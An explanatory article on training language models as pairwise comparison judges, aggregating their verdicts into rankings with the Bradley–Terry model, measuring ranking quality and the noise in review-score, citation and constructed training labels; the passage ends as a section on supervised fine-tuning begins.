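# Training AI models to judge relative quality by comparison, and combining pairwise verdicts into one ranking

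## What is a comparison judge, and what does it produce?

A comparison judge is a language model that reads two items and names the better one. The items can be chatbot answers, student essays or scientific papers. The judge gives one verdict per pair, and a statistical procedure combines the verdicts into a single ranking of the whole collection.

A conference that wants to rank 634 submissions by quality, for example, would usually have a few reviewers score each paper and then sort the papers by average score. It could instead ask repeatedly which of two papers is better. But 634 papers form 200,661 pairs, far too many for human reviewers, so this is only practical with a machine as judge and a method that needs only a fraction of the pairs. The resulting ranking can be useful even if machines play no part in acceptance decisions. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM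 Comparative Ranking* (2026) proposes using a rough ranking of this kind to find papers near the acceptance line, so that organisers can assign extra reviews to them.

### Pointwise, pairwise and listwise judging

A judge is a model that evaluates items. *JudgeStealer* (2026) defines three formats of judging by what the model receives and returns. A pointwise judge receives one paper and returns a score, such as 6 out of 10. A pairwise judge receives two papers and returns the better one, though some designs also allow a tie. A listwise judge receives several papers and returns them in order of quality.

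The formats require different amounts of computation. Doubling the number of papers doubles the number of pointwise scores but roughly quadruples the number of pairs. A listwise judge gets the most context, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) classes its computational needs as similar to those of pointwise scoring. Pairwise judging has nonetheless been studied a good deal, mostly for judging the output of other language models. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists automatic model evaluation and learning from AI feedback among the applications of pairwise judging.

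In practice, the formats mix. For *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of a judge for chatbot answers. One version reads two answers and names the better. Another reads two answers and scores each, and the higher score wins. A pointwise version reads a single answer and scores it from 0 to 10, but the researchers still trained it on pairs, having it score the two answers separately and checking only whether the better one got the higher score. The judge in *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also reads two answers together and scores each from 1 to 10. A judge that gives scores is therefore pointwise only if it scores each item without seeing the other.

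Pointwise scores are easy to convert into pairwise verdicts, by comparing two scores, or into a ranking, by sorting them. Converting pairwise verdicts into a ranking is harder, because the verdicts may not cover every pair and may contradict one another.

### What training does to a language model

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and training the model means changing those numbers.

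The first and longest stage of training uses an enormous body of text and produces a model that continues passages but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model at this stage. When prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model correctly names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the rights of plant breeders. A model at this stage would make a poor judge, because when shown two abstracts it might well write a third instead of comparing them.

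Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training on example answers. Developers collect prompts, pair each with a good answer, and adjust the model's parameters to make it more likely to reproduce that answer word by word. For a comparison judge, the prompt contains two papers, and the example answer is a short written comparison that ends in a choice. According to Lambert, this stage mainly teaches formatting and basic instruction following. It trains the model to sound like the examples and gives the verdict word no more weight than any other word.

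Reinforcement learning works without example answers. The model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward answers more probable. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) lists human annotators, separately trained reward models, stronger language models and fixed rules among the possible sources of this feedback. A fixed rule is enough for a comparison judge. In the basic scheme of Whitehouse and colleagues, a verdict earns 1 if it matches the label for the pair and 0 otherwise. This reward is easy to compute because nobody has to grade the reasoning behind the verdict, but a lucky guess earns as much as a careful comparison.

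Developers have to supply a full written answer to each prompt for SFT, but only the name of the better item for this kind of reinforcement learning.

### From labelled pairs to a ranking

CNPE (Comparison-Native framework for Paper Evaluation) covers every stage, from training the judge to combining its verdicts into a ranking. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking*, built it on a small language model with 7 billion parameters and tested it on 634 papers from ICLR 2025, a large machine learning conference. The judge reads only titles and abstracts.

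The small model is trained on pairs of papers that human reviewers have already scored. The label for each pair marks the paper with the higher average score as better, so a paper that averaged 7 is labelled better than one that averaged 5. A much larger language model writes comparisons of about 200 words each, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the small model to reproduce them. During reinforcement learning, the small model then writes several comparisons of its own for each pair and is rewarded for those that choose the higher-scored paper.

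After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the judge compares unseen papers. Zheng and colleagues select 5% of the possible pairs among the 634 papers. For each pair, they instruct the model to act as a conference area chair, who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision, and they allow it to accept only one of the two papers. The model returns a short review of each paper and a choice. It cannot declare a tie, and it does not state how much better the chosen paper is.

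Aggregation then combines the verdicts into one ranking. CNPE uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each paper a latent (unobserved) score, choosing the scores that together best explain the verdicts. A win over a strong paper therefore counts for more than a win over a weak one. CNPE ranks the papers by these scores. Zheng and colleagues then treat the top 31.4% (about 199 of the 634 papers) as accepted. That percentage was ICLR's average acceptance rate over the two preceding years.

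The judge produces a verdict with some written reasoning for each pair, and combining the verdicts gives a ranking of the collection. Only the differences between the latent scores carry information, because adding the same amount to every score changes neither the fit nor the order. The ranking alone therefore can't show whether the top paper is good or merely better than the others in the batch.

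Other systems leave out part of this sequence. *From Replication to Redesign* (2025) describes a forerunner of CNPE that also ranks papers using pairwise verdicts and the Bradley–Terry model, but its judges are general-purpose language models not specially trained to compare papers. Chen and colleagues skipped SFT and trained their judges by reinforcement learning alone. Their work and *J1* both cover the judgement of single pairs but not the ranking of a collection.

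### History

The statistical half of the method is much older than language models. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Thurstone noted that one person, asked to compare the same two specimens on different occasions, does not always give the same answer. He used the proportion of answers each way to work out how far apart the specimens lie on a scale. He intended the method for things whose quality has no physical unit, such as handwriting and children's drawings. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented a simpler model, now called the Bradley-Terry model, which the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had studied in the 1920s. Christiano, Leike and colleagues brought comparisons into modern reinforcement learning with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or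 a video game and asked which they preferred. They fitted a reward model to the choices, following Bradley and Terry, and trained the robot or game player to maximise the predicted reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback. The reward model learned from comparisons but was itself pointwise, meaning that it gave each clip its own score. In 2025 researchers began to use reinforcement learning on the judge itself, so that a language model writes out its reasoning and earns a reward for reaching the right verdict. Chen and colleagues present their judges, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, as the first small ones trained this way, and *J1* followed within weeks.

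### Measuring the result

Several figures in this literature have similar names but measure different things. Accuracy on single pairs is the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict matches the label, and it involves no ranking. A judge that gets 70 of 100 pairs right scores 0.70, while random guessing would score about 0.50. Some benchmarks use a stricter measure, position-consistent accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only if the judge gets it right with the two items shown in either order. Guessing independently each time would then score about 0.25.

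The final ranking is evaluated separately, by comparing it with a reference ranking. For CNPE, the reference orders papers by their reviewers' average scores. One common measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings. This is easy to confuse with the judge's accuracy on single pairs, but Zheng and colleagues compute it from the final scores rather than the raw verdicts, so it includes pairs that the judge never compared. It can also be higher than the judge's own accuracy, because each paper takes part in dozens of comparisons and a few wrong verdicts may not move it far.

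Spearman's rho compares positions instead of pairs. It takes the difference between each item's positions in the two rankings, squares and adds these differences, and rescales the sum so that identical rankings give 1 and exactly reversed rankings give −1. Unrelated rankings give a value near 0. The example below shows how the two measures behave for four papers whose reference order is A, B, C, D.

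| Ranking produced | Pairs in the right order | Pairwise accuracy | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 6 of 6 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| A, C, B, D | 5 of 6 | 0.83 | 0.8 |
| C, B, A, D | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| B, C, D, A | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | −0.2 |
| D, C, B, A | 0 of 6 | 0.00 | −1.0 |

The rankings C, B, A, D and B, C, D, A get equally many pairs right, but the second puts the best paper last. Because rho squares the differences in rank, one large displacement lowers rho more than several small ones.

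Neither measure gives special weight to the top of the list, which is often the part that matters. Zheng and colleagues cover this with MAP@20 (mean average precision at 20), which looks only at the first 20 places and treats a paper as relevant if it lies above the acceptance threshold. At each relevant paper, the calculation takes the share of papers down to that point that are relevant. It then adds up these shares and divides by 20, or by the number of relevant papers if there are fewer than 20. With only four places, a list that runs relevant, relevant, relevant, irrelevant scores (1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.75. If the irrelevant paper comes first instead, the shares are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, and the score falls to 0.48. Mistakes near the top lower the score most. The order among relevant papers makes no difference, so any 20 papers above the threshold get a perfect score, even if they are not the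 20 best.

A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. In the ICLR test, DeepReview-14B, which scores papers one at a time, almost matches CNPE on Spearman's rho (0.40 against 0.41) but falls far behind on MAP@20 (0.15 against 0.71).

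## Is comparing two items more reliable than scoring each one?

Comparing items two at a time usually puts more pairs from a collection in the right order than scoring each item separately. Scoring can be more accurate when the worse item has the more appealing style, and a comparison can't show whether either item is good.

### The case against scores

A score depends on the scale of whoever gives it. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) describes two reviewers who each read a different paper. The lenient reviewer never scores below 0.6 out of 1 and the strict one never scores above 0.4, so the lenient reviewer's paper gets the higher score whichever paper is better. If one reviewer had read both papers, their leniency or strictness would have cancelled out.

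Scoring scales also differ between conferences and years, which Zheng and colleagues give as their main reason for training CNPE on comparisons. A model trained to predict scores may learn what a 6 means at one conference, which is of little use at another.

A single language model doesn't have the problem of differing reviewers, but its scores still depend on the scale in its instructions. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) changed only the range of numbers. After all the results were converted to a common range, 14.2% of scores on the alternative scales differed by more than 10 points from those on a five-point scale.

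Models also tend to use only a few of the available values. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) calls this heaping and reports that Llama-3.3-70B gave most texts in one dataset either a 1 or an 8. In *The Format is the Filter* (2026), Gondara, Novikova and colleagues asked three models to score 15,406 chatbot answers from 0 to 100. The models used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values, mostly multiples of five. The researchers measured the scale's real resolution as the inverse of the chance that two random answers get the same score. If that chance is 1 in 10, the scale separates answers no better than ten equally used values would. By this measure, the 0–100 scale was equivalent to 7 to 10 levels, and a 1–5 scale to 3 or 4.

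*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) offers a partial explanation. Most answers look good when a model rates them one at a time, so the ratings cluster near the top of the scale.

When scores cluster around a few values, they produce ties, and tied items can't be ranked against each other. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers, both by scoring each answer separately and by comparing the two directly. The separate scores tied on 59.8% of pairs, while direct comparison tied on 3.9%. Counting a tie as half right, scoring was correct 60.5% of the time and comparison 80.6%. GPT-5 could often tell apart answers it had scored equally. When the scores tied but the reference labels favoured one answer, direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time. However, the pairs included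 500 easy ones with a deliberately unhelpful answer, and the advantage of comparison was less consistent when the judge chose among four answers.

Evaluators can reduce ties without comparing items. A model assigns a probability to every possible score, and evaluators usually keep only the most likely one. *TrustJudge* (2025) proposes averaging the scores instead, weighted by their probabilities. If a model gives one answer a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and gives another answer a 90% chance of a 7 and a 10% chance of an 8, both would usually score 7. Their weighted averages are 7.4 and 7.1.

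### What a comparison leaves out

People can be more accurate when they compare two items directly than when they score each one, even though scores can be converted into comparisons and not the other way round. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested this on people with seven tasks, such as guessing ages from photographs. Some participants gave numbers, which were then converted into comparisons, and others chose the larger of two items. Direct comparison produced fewer errors on all seven tasks and was also faster, so people evidently don't compare two items by scoring each one and subtracting. The difference in errors was sometimes small. For distances between cities, the error rates were 17% for direct comparison and 46% for converted scores, and for rating advertising taglines they were 29% and 31%.

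Comparisons discard information that can matter. A verdict is the same whether one paper is slightly better or far better than the other. It also doesn't measure either paper against an absolute standard, so CNPE would accept the same share of a batch even if every paper in it were weak.

Even badly calibrated scores can help identify the better paper. Wang and Shah prove this for two reviewers who are each randomly assigned one of two papers. Rankings don't help here, because each reviewer has ranked only one paper. With scores, one can pick the higher-scored paper with a probability somewhat above one half, and raise that probability as the gap between the scores grows. This rule beats a coin toss for any pair of scales on which better papers get higher scores, though the improvement may be small.

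A compromise is to collect scores but use only which of two scores is higher. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) analysed 480 chatbot answers scored by a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, using GPT-5's scores as a reference. The small model gave exactly 0.85 to 61% of the answers, and its scores had a linear correlation of only 0.39 with the reference. But when two of its scores differed, the higher one belonged to the better answer 73.6% of the time, rising to 82% for pairs with a large gap in the reference scores. When its scores tied, either answer was almost equally likely to be the better one.

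The sign of the difference between two scores is therefore more reliable than the scores themselves when the scale drifts or scores bunch together, as long as better items still tend to score higher. Stretching or shifting the whole scale changes the scores but not the sign. Sood also looked at 49 pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the sign was right in 22 of the 26 pairs that weren't tied. That figure overstates the sign's reliability because 18 of the 26 pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer. On the other eight, the sign was right only four times.

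### A direct test of two judges

Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, compared three judging formats using LunarLander, a simple game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. Yu took 279 moments from games played by a program in training, with several continuations from each, and wrote a text description of every continuation. Two language models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored each description from 0 to 10, ranked all the continuations from the same moment, and compared some of them two at a time. The game's reward determined which continuation was better. A tie counted as half right, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

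| Judge | Scoring | Ranking a group | Comparing two | Pairs with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 47% |
| Flash (stronger) | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 50% |

Both judges did clearly better when they ranked or compared descriptions than when they scored them. The stronger judge did slightly better than the weaker one at ranking but slightly worse at scoring. Yu attributes the worse scoring to its use of extreme scores. It gave a 9 to 731 of the 2,046 descriptions and a 0 to another 274, so half of the pairs tied, compared with only 2.7% when it ranked the same descriptions. Ties explain only part of the gap between its scoring and its ranking. The figures imply that its scores were right on about 61% of the untied pairs, which is still below the accuracy of its rankings across all pairs.

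None of these accuracies is high, partly because the reward didn't quite match the goal the judges were given, which was to prefer a lander that came to rest on the pad. In many games that ran out of time, the lander was already standing still but got no landing bonus because its engines were firing slightly. The judges often, and reasonably, disagreed with the reward in these cases. Their rankings were essentially always right when exactly one lander had crashed, but every format was close to guessing when two outcomes were nearly equal.

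### When comparison makes judges easier to mislead

The contrary evidence comes mostly from tests in which style favors one answer and quality favors the other. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from several chatbots. Four judge models each showed which of two answers they preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer in a more assertive, more complex or more flattering style, with instructions not to change the facts. When the judges evaluated the pair again, the rewritten answer won about 35% of the time under comparison and about 9% under scoring.

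These questions have no single correct answer, so the flips show that the verdicts were unstable but not which ones were wrong. In a second experiment, Tripathi and colleagues used formatting instructions that a program could check. One answer followed all the instructions and the other broke at least one. Making the worse answer more assertive sharply reduced the accuracy of comparison, especially when that answer broke only one or two instructions, but barely affected the accuracy of scoring.

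The judges were also given pairs that followed the instructions equally well, so a tie was the right answer. Scoring tied on 85% to 93% of these pairs, while comparison tied on only 2% to 7%, even though the judges could have declared a tie. Scoring's tendency to produce ties makes it poor at separating close items, but it was an advantage here.

In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) found that whether comparing or scoring works better depends on the pairs. They tested several models on ordinary pairs from MT-Bench and on adversarial pairs, in which the worse answer looks polished but doesn't follow the instruction. The figures are the percentage of verdicts that agreed with human labels.

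| Judge | Ordinary: scoring | Ordinary: comparing | Adversarial: scoring | Adversarial: comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52 | 61 | 52 | 36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62 | 67 | 78 | 68 |
| GPT-4 | 55 | 68 | 83 | 78 |
| GPT-4o | 52 | 69 | 88 | 86 |

Comparison was consistently more accurate than scoring on the ordinary pairs and less accurate on the adversarial ones, but the gap on the adversarial pairs shrank from 16 points for the weakest model to 2 for the strongest. These models are now old, and the trend suggests that current ones would be harder to fool this way. Training a model to evaluate text doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Prometheus 2, a 7-billion-parameter model built for evaluation, got 49% of the adversarial pairs right by scoring and 39% by comparing.

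Jeong and colleagues also read the judge's reasoning for 100 wrong verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer but chose it anyway. They propose having the judge write about each answer separately before comparing them. This raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 68% to 78% on the adversarial pairs, but lowered it from 67% to 64% on the ordinary ones.

Gondara and colleagues found that, even without adversarial pairs, their comparison formats picked out the best answer less often than 0–100 scores did. Part of the reason is position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an item because it is shown first or second. The researchers showed each pair in only one order, so this bias directly affected the results. They also used GPT-4's scores, not human choices, to determine which answer was best.

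### Putting separate rankings on a common scale

Comparisons can include an absolute standard. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) added one for search engines, where each query has its own list of documents. The top document in one list may be excellent, while the top document in another may be barely relevant.

Their judge model first reads the documents for a query in groups of ten and rates them against one another. The researchers keep only the differences between these ratings and fit a Bradley–Terry model to get each document's latent score within its query. The judge then answers five yes/no questions about each document. The easiest asks whether the topic is related to the query, and the hardest asks whether the document treats it in depth. Because the questions are the same for every query, the answers link the separate rankings:

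P(document *i* passes criterion *c*) = σ(γ<sub>c</sub>(τ<sub>j</sub>θ<sub>i</sub> + α<sub>j</sub> − β<sub>c</sub>))

Here θ<sub>i</sub> is the document's latent score within query *j*, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>) turns any number into a probability. β<sub>c</sub> is the criterion's difficulty, and γ<sub>c</sub> describes how sharply it separates good documents from bad ones. For each query, the method estimates α<sub>j</sub>, which shifts all the scores up or down, and τ<sub>j</sub>, which stretches or compresses them. Since τ<sub>j</sub> is always positive, these adjustments never change the order of documents within a query.

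Suppose the best documents for two queries both have a latent score of 1, and τ is 1 for both queries. If α is 2 for the first query and −2 for the second, the adjusted scores are 3 and −1. One criterion is whether the document directly answers the query, and in one of the test collections it had a difficulty of 0.71 and a γ of 1.16. The first document would have a 93% chance of meeting this criterion and the second a 12% chance, so only the first is likely to be useful, even though both rank first for their queries.

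To check the results, 46 people graded documents without seeing the scores. The adjustment raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795. When documents from all queries were pooled, the correlation for individual documents rose from between 0.64 and 0.69 to between 0.75 and 0.83, depending on the collection. The adjusted scores ranked a useful document above a useless one 91% of the time, compared with 65% for the benchmarks' existing labels.

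The yes/no questions alone were about as good at telling competing search systems apart, but they left many documents tied, and the ranking broke these ties. The human graders' questions were designed to resemble the judge's criteria, which probably increased agreement between the graders and the judge. Schmidt and colleagues tested the method only on search. Applying it to papers from different conferences would require criteria that mean the same thing at each conference.

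### Choosing a format

Comparison is better than scoring when the aim is to order a single batch, the items are close in quality, and there is no stable scale. Ranking the submissions to one conference is an example. Scoring is better when an item has to meet a fixed standard, when many items are equally good, or when authors can gain by polishing the style of weak work. If the task needs both a fine ordering and a fixed standard, shared criteria can supply the standard.

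The amount of random error in each format also matters. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that, for an equal number of judgements, comparison has the lower worst-case error if its noise variance, multiplied by a factor that depends on the noise and the spread of quality, is below the noise variance of the scores. This condition doesn't depend on the number of items or judgements. Shah and colleagues recommend estimating the noise by trying both formats on a few items with known answers.

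Training can matter more than format. In the ICLR test by Zheng and colleagues, general-purpose models that compared papers had a lower Spearman's rho than DeepReview-14B, which scores each paper separately but was trained to review papers.

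## Where do the correct answers for training come from?

A comparison reward needs a label for every pair, but nobody can look up which of two papers is really better, so developers use a proxy for quality. CNPE uses reviewers' scores, SciJudgeBench uses citation counts, and *J1* uses pairs of chatbot answers in which one is worse by design. Because the judge is rewarded for agreeing with the proxy, it can also learn to prefer whatever raises a paper's score or citation count without making the paper better.

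### Review scores

For CNPE, Zheng and colleagues label the paper with the higher average score from ICLR's reviewers as the better of each pair, which requires no extra reviewing. Two filters then remove most of the possible pairs.

The first filter keeps a pair only if the two averages differ by at least 1.5 points. If one paper averages 5.7 and another 6.0, a slightly more generous reviewer could have reversed the label, so training on the pair would teach the judge little. The filter removes much of this noise, but it also removes the close pairs that the judge will have to compare after training, which usually include papers just above and below the acceptance line. Training only on wide gaps may also let the judge succeed by spotting weak papers, without learning to choose between two good ones.

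The second filter allows each paper in only one pair. Zheng and colleagues want varied training examples, and a judge trained on 50 pairs containing the same excellent paper might learn to recognise that paper. The rule makes the training set much smaller, since 10,000 papers give at most 5,000 of the almost 50 million possible pairs. It also excludes examples of the same paper winning one comparison and losing another. Such examples would show the judge that the verdict depends on both papers.

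### How far reviewers agree

Two experiments at NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, measured how much review outcomes depend on who the reviewers are. In 2014 the organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 papers were on both lists.

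The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results. The committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, compared with the 35% expected if they had accepted the same share at random. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. They agreed least on which papers to highlight. One committee chose 29 for talks or other special attention and the other chose 25, with only three in common, although these choices also depended on how many people a paper might interest.

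Carelessness explains only part of this disagreement, and many pairs of papers may have no single correct order. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked senior committee members about papers on which the committees had split. Respondents called the paper borderline in 48% of the replies and thought the other committee was right in only 7%. *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (2022) reports that authors who had one paper accepted and another rejected at the same conference ranked the rejected paper higher for scientific contribution 34% of the time. Co-authors disagreed at a similar rate about which of their joint papers was better.

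CNPE's labels depend on average reviewer scores rather than acceptance decisions, but average scores are noisy too. The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021. Jiang and Ng's *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)* reports a rank correlation of only 0.41 between the scores of two individual reviewers at ICLR 2025, the source of CNPE's test papers. Averaging several reviewers' scores makes the labels more reliable than that figure suggests.

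Cortes and Lawrence split each 2014 score into three parts: the quality on which reviewers agree, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so personal opinion affected the scores about as much as shared quality did.

These variances give a rough idea of how well the 1.5-point filter works. Suppose three reviewers score each paper and all three parts follow a normal distribution. If two papers' averages differ by a third of a point, the paper with the higher average has more shared quality about 61% of the time. If they differ by 1.5 points, this rises to about 90%. The true figures are probably lower, because under the same assumptions the two committees' averages, corrected for leniency, would have a correlation of about 0.75, and Cortes and Lawrence observed 0.55.

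AI may also be producing a growing share of review scores. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* mentions a 2025 conference that found 21% of its peer reviews were likely AI-generated. A judge trained on such scores partly learns to imitate other language models.

### Citations

Citations reflect how other researchers used a paper after it appeared, which can differ considerably from what reviewers thought of it. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared review scores with citation counts on a logarithmic scale. The correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero, among the 414 accepted papers, and 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers they could trace. Reviewers were apparently better at recognising weak papers than at predicting which good ones would be influential. One rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

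In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built SciJudgeBench from citation counts. They started with 2.1 million papers from arXiv, a public archive of research papers, and paired papers from the same subfield with similar dates. They labeled the paper with more citations as the better one. They kept a pair only if the difference was at least 8 citations and at least 30% of the higher count. For example, a pair with 10 and 2 citations passes, but a pair with 100 and 80 doesn't, because the difference is only 20% of the higher count.

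This produced 720,341 training pairs. The method needs no reviewers and works in any field that records citations, but physics supplies 83% of the pairs. The same paper can appear in several pairs, unlike in CNPE's training set. The main test set has stricter thresholds (at least 32 citations and 50%), so its labels are less ambiguous than the training labels and its pairs are probably easier to judge.

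Citation counts also depend on things other than quality:

- **Popularity.** A modest paper on a fashionable topic can attract more citations than an excellent one on a neglected topic. Matching by subfield only partly corrects for this, since one subfield can contain both. Tong and colleagues therefore built a test set of 245 pairs with closely related titles and abstracts.
- **Prestige.** Well-known researchers and institutions may attract more citations for the same work. The judge doesn't see authors' names, but prestige still affects the labels, and an abstract may hint at a large laboratory's resources. In another test set, of 541 pairs, both papers share a computer science faculty member, a subfield and a quarter of publication. Their other authors can still differ.
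- **Timing.** Older papers have had longer to collect citations, which is why Tong and colleagues match dates. But the count is a snapshot, and they acknowledge that some papers become influential only later. A label can therefore be right after one year and wrong after ten.

Training still improved the accuracy of the two main judges by 8 to 12 percentage points on both of these controlled test sets, so the judges had learned to do more than recognise broad topics or famous research groups. The tests can't show that they learned to judge quality, because the labels are still citation counts.

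The judge's instructions include both papers' publication dates and the current date, and its stated task is to pick the paper with more citations rather than the better one. In one example, the judge correctly favours a paper on an optimisation method, giving as one reason that interest in such methods will last longer than interest in ways of generating training data. That is a sensible reason to predict more citations, but it is weak evidence of how well the researchers did their work.

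Citations and review scores agree when the differences are large. Tong and colleagues tested their judges on pairs of ICLR papers whose average review scores differed by a median of 6.1 points, and the best citation-trained judge chose the higher-scored paper in 88.5% of pairs. This is consistent with the result from NeurIPS 2014, where the correlation disappeared among papers that were all good enough to accept.

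### Pairs with a known answer

A third approach is to create the worse item deliberately. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) does this for chatbot answers. A language model answers a user's instruction, then writes a changed instruction that is "highly relevant but not semantically identical" to the original, and a good answer to the changed one. If the original instruction asks how vaccines work, the changed one might ask how factories make them. The second answer may be accurate and well written, but it answers the wrong question, so the first counts as the better one.

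Whitehouse and colleagues made 17,000 of *J1*'s 22,000 training pairs this way, using real instructions from chatbot users. The other 5,000 use mathematics problems with known solutions, and the losing answer in each pair is one where a language model reached the wrong result.

The method lets a program check a judge's verdicts on a subjective task. The developers know which of two explanations of vaccines responds to the user's instruction because they built the pair that way, even if people may disagree about which explanation is better. The program compares the judge's verdict with this known answer. Developers can also produce new pairs easily whenever they need them.

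The labels can still be wrong, since an answer to the changed instruction may also suit the original one. Wang and colleagues reduce this risk by sampling 15 judgements of each pair from the current model and discarding the pair if none matches the label. Like CNPE's 1.5-point filter, this removes some wrongly labelled pairs, but also some of the hardest correctly labelled ones.

A larger problem is that the judge may learn a shortcut. If the losing answer always responds to a different question, the judge only needs to check which answer fits the instruction, and never has to decide which of two relevant answers is clearer, deeper or more useful. On the mathematics problems, it can solve the problem itself and compare the final results, ignoring the quality of the reasoning. The winning and losing answers also come from different prompts, so they could differ in length or style in ways the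 judge learns to detect.

These labels work well on some tests. Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on constructed pairs and raised its score on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, from 75.4% to 88.3%. Training on a dataset with human ratings raised the same model's score only to 85.6%. But on MT-Bench, training on the constructed pairs barely changed the model's agreement with human preferences, from 77.8% to 78.9%.

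The larger *J1* model shows a similar pattern. Training raised its score from 65.7% to 72.9% on pairs with an objectively correct answer, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on pairs labelled by human preference. Constructed pairs may teach a judge to find definite mistakes more than to share people's tastes, although the smaller *J1* model improved by about 4 points on both kinds of pair. The human labels may also be too inconsistent for any judge to agree with them much more often.

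This method would be difficult to apply to research papers. Developers could damage an abstract by removing a result or inserting a contradiction, but the judge might then learn to detect damage, and two genuine submissions rarely differ in that way.

### How wrong labels limit measured accuracy

Suppose a test has 100 pairs and 20 of the labels are wrong. A judge that always chooses the better item matches the 80 correct labels and misses the other 20, so its measured accuracy is 80%. A judge that is really right 90% of the time matches 72 of the correct labels. It also matches 2 of the wrong ones, by making the same mistake as the label, so it scores 74%. In general, if *a* is the judge's true accuracy and *e* is the share of wrong labels, and the two kinds of error are independent, then:

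measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

| True accuracy | No wrong labels | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 90% | 80% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 74% |
| 70% | 70% | 66% | 62% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Wrong labels lower the maximum score and also make judges look more alike. If 20% of labels are wrong, a true 20-point difference between two judges shrinks to 12 points.

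The 2021 NeurIPS experiment gives a rough estimate of how accurately a judge could predict which of two papers gets the higher review score. If two committees' average scores follow a normal distribution with correlation *r*, they order a random pair of papers the same way with probability 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π. For *r* = 0.586, the unrounded figure for 2021, this is 70%. A judge that knew exactly what the two committees' scores have in common would have a correlation of √0.586, or 0.77, with either committee, and would match its order on 78% of pairs. If ICLR's scores are about as noisy, the maximum for CNPE's pairwise accuracy, which was 0.64, is roughly 0.78, not 1.

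Random errors do less harm in training than in testing. If 20% of labels are wrong, choosing the better paper earns the reward 80% of the time and choosing the worse one earns it 20%. Training still favours the better choice, but the advantage is 60 percentage points instead of 100. If 40% are wrong, the advantage falls to 20 points, which is a good reason to leave out pairs with nearly equal scores.

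More data doesn't correct errors that all point the same way. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that both choose papers by the number of references. The committees would agree perfectly and still be wrong. If 20 of the 100 labels in the earlier example were wrong because reviewers favoured long reference lists, a judge that learned this preference could score 100%, while one that always chose the better paper would score 80%. Training would reward the judge for repeating the reviewers' mistake, and its score would also improve on a test labelled by the same reviewers.

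## What does supervised fine-tuning add before reinforcement learning?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a small model to imitate finished comparisons, so reinforcement learning starts from a model that already writes usable ones. In CNPE, the two stages together produce a much better ranking than either stage alone. But other judges do well without SFT, and its measured benefit is sometimes small.

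### Learning from a larger model's comparisons

The larger model is called the teacher and the smaller one the student. The teacher reads a pair of papers and writes a short comparison that ends in a choice. For each token in this text, training slightly adjusts the student's parameters to make that token more probable, given the two papers and the teacher's preceding tokens.

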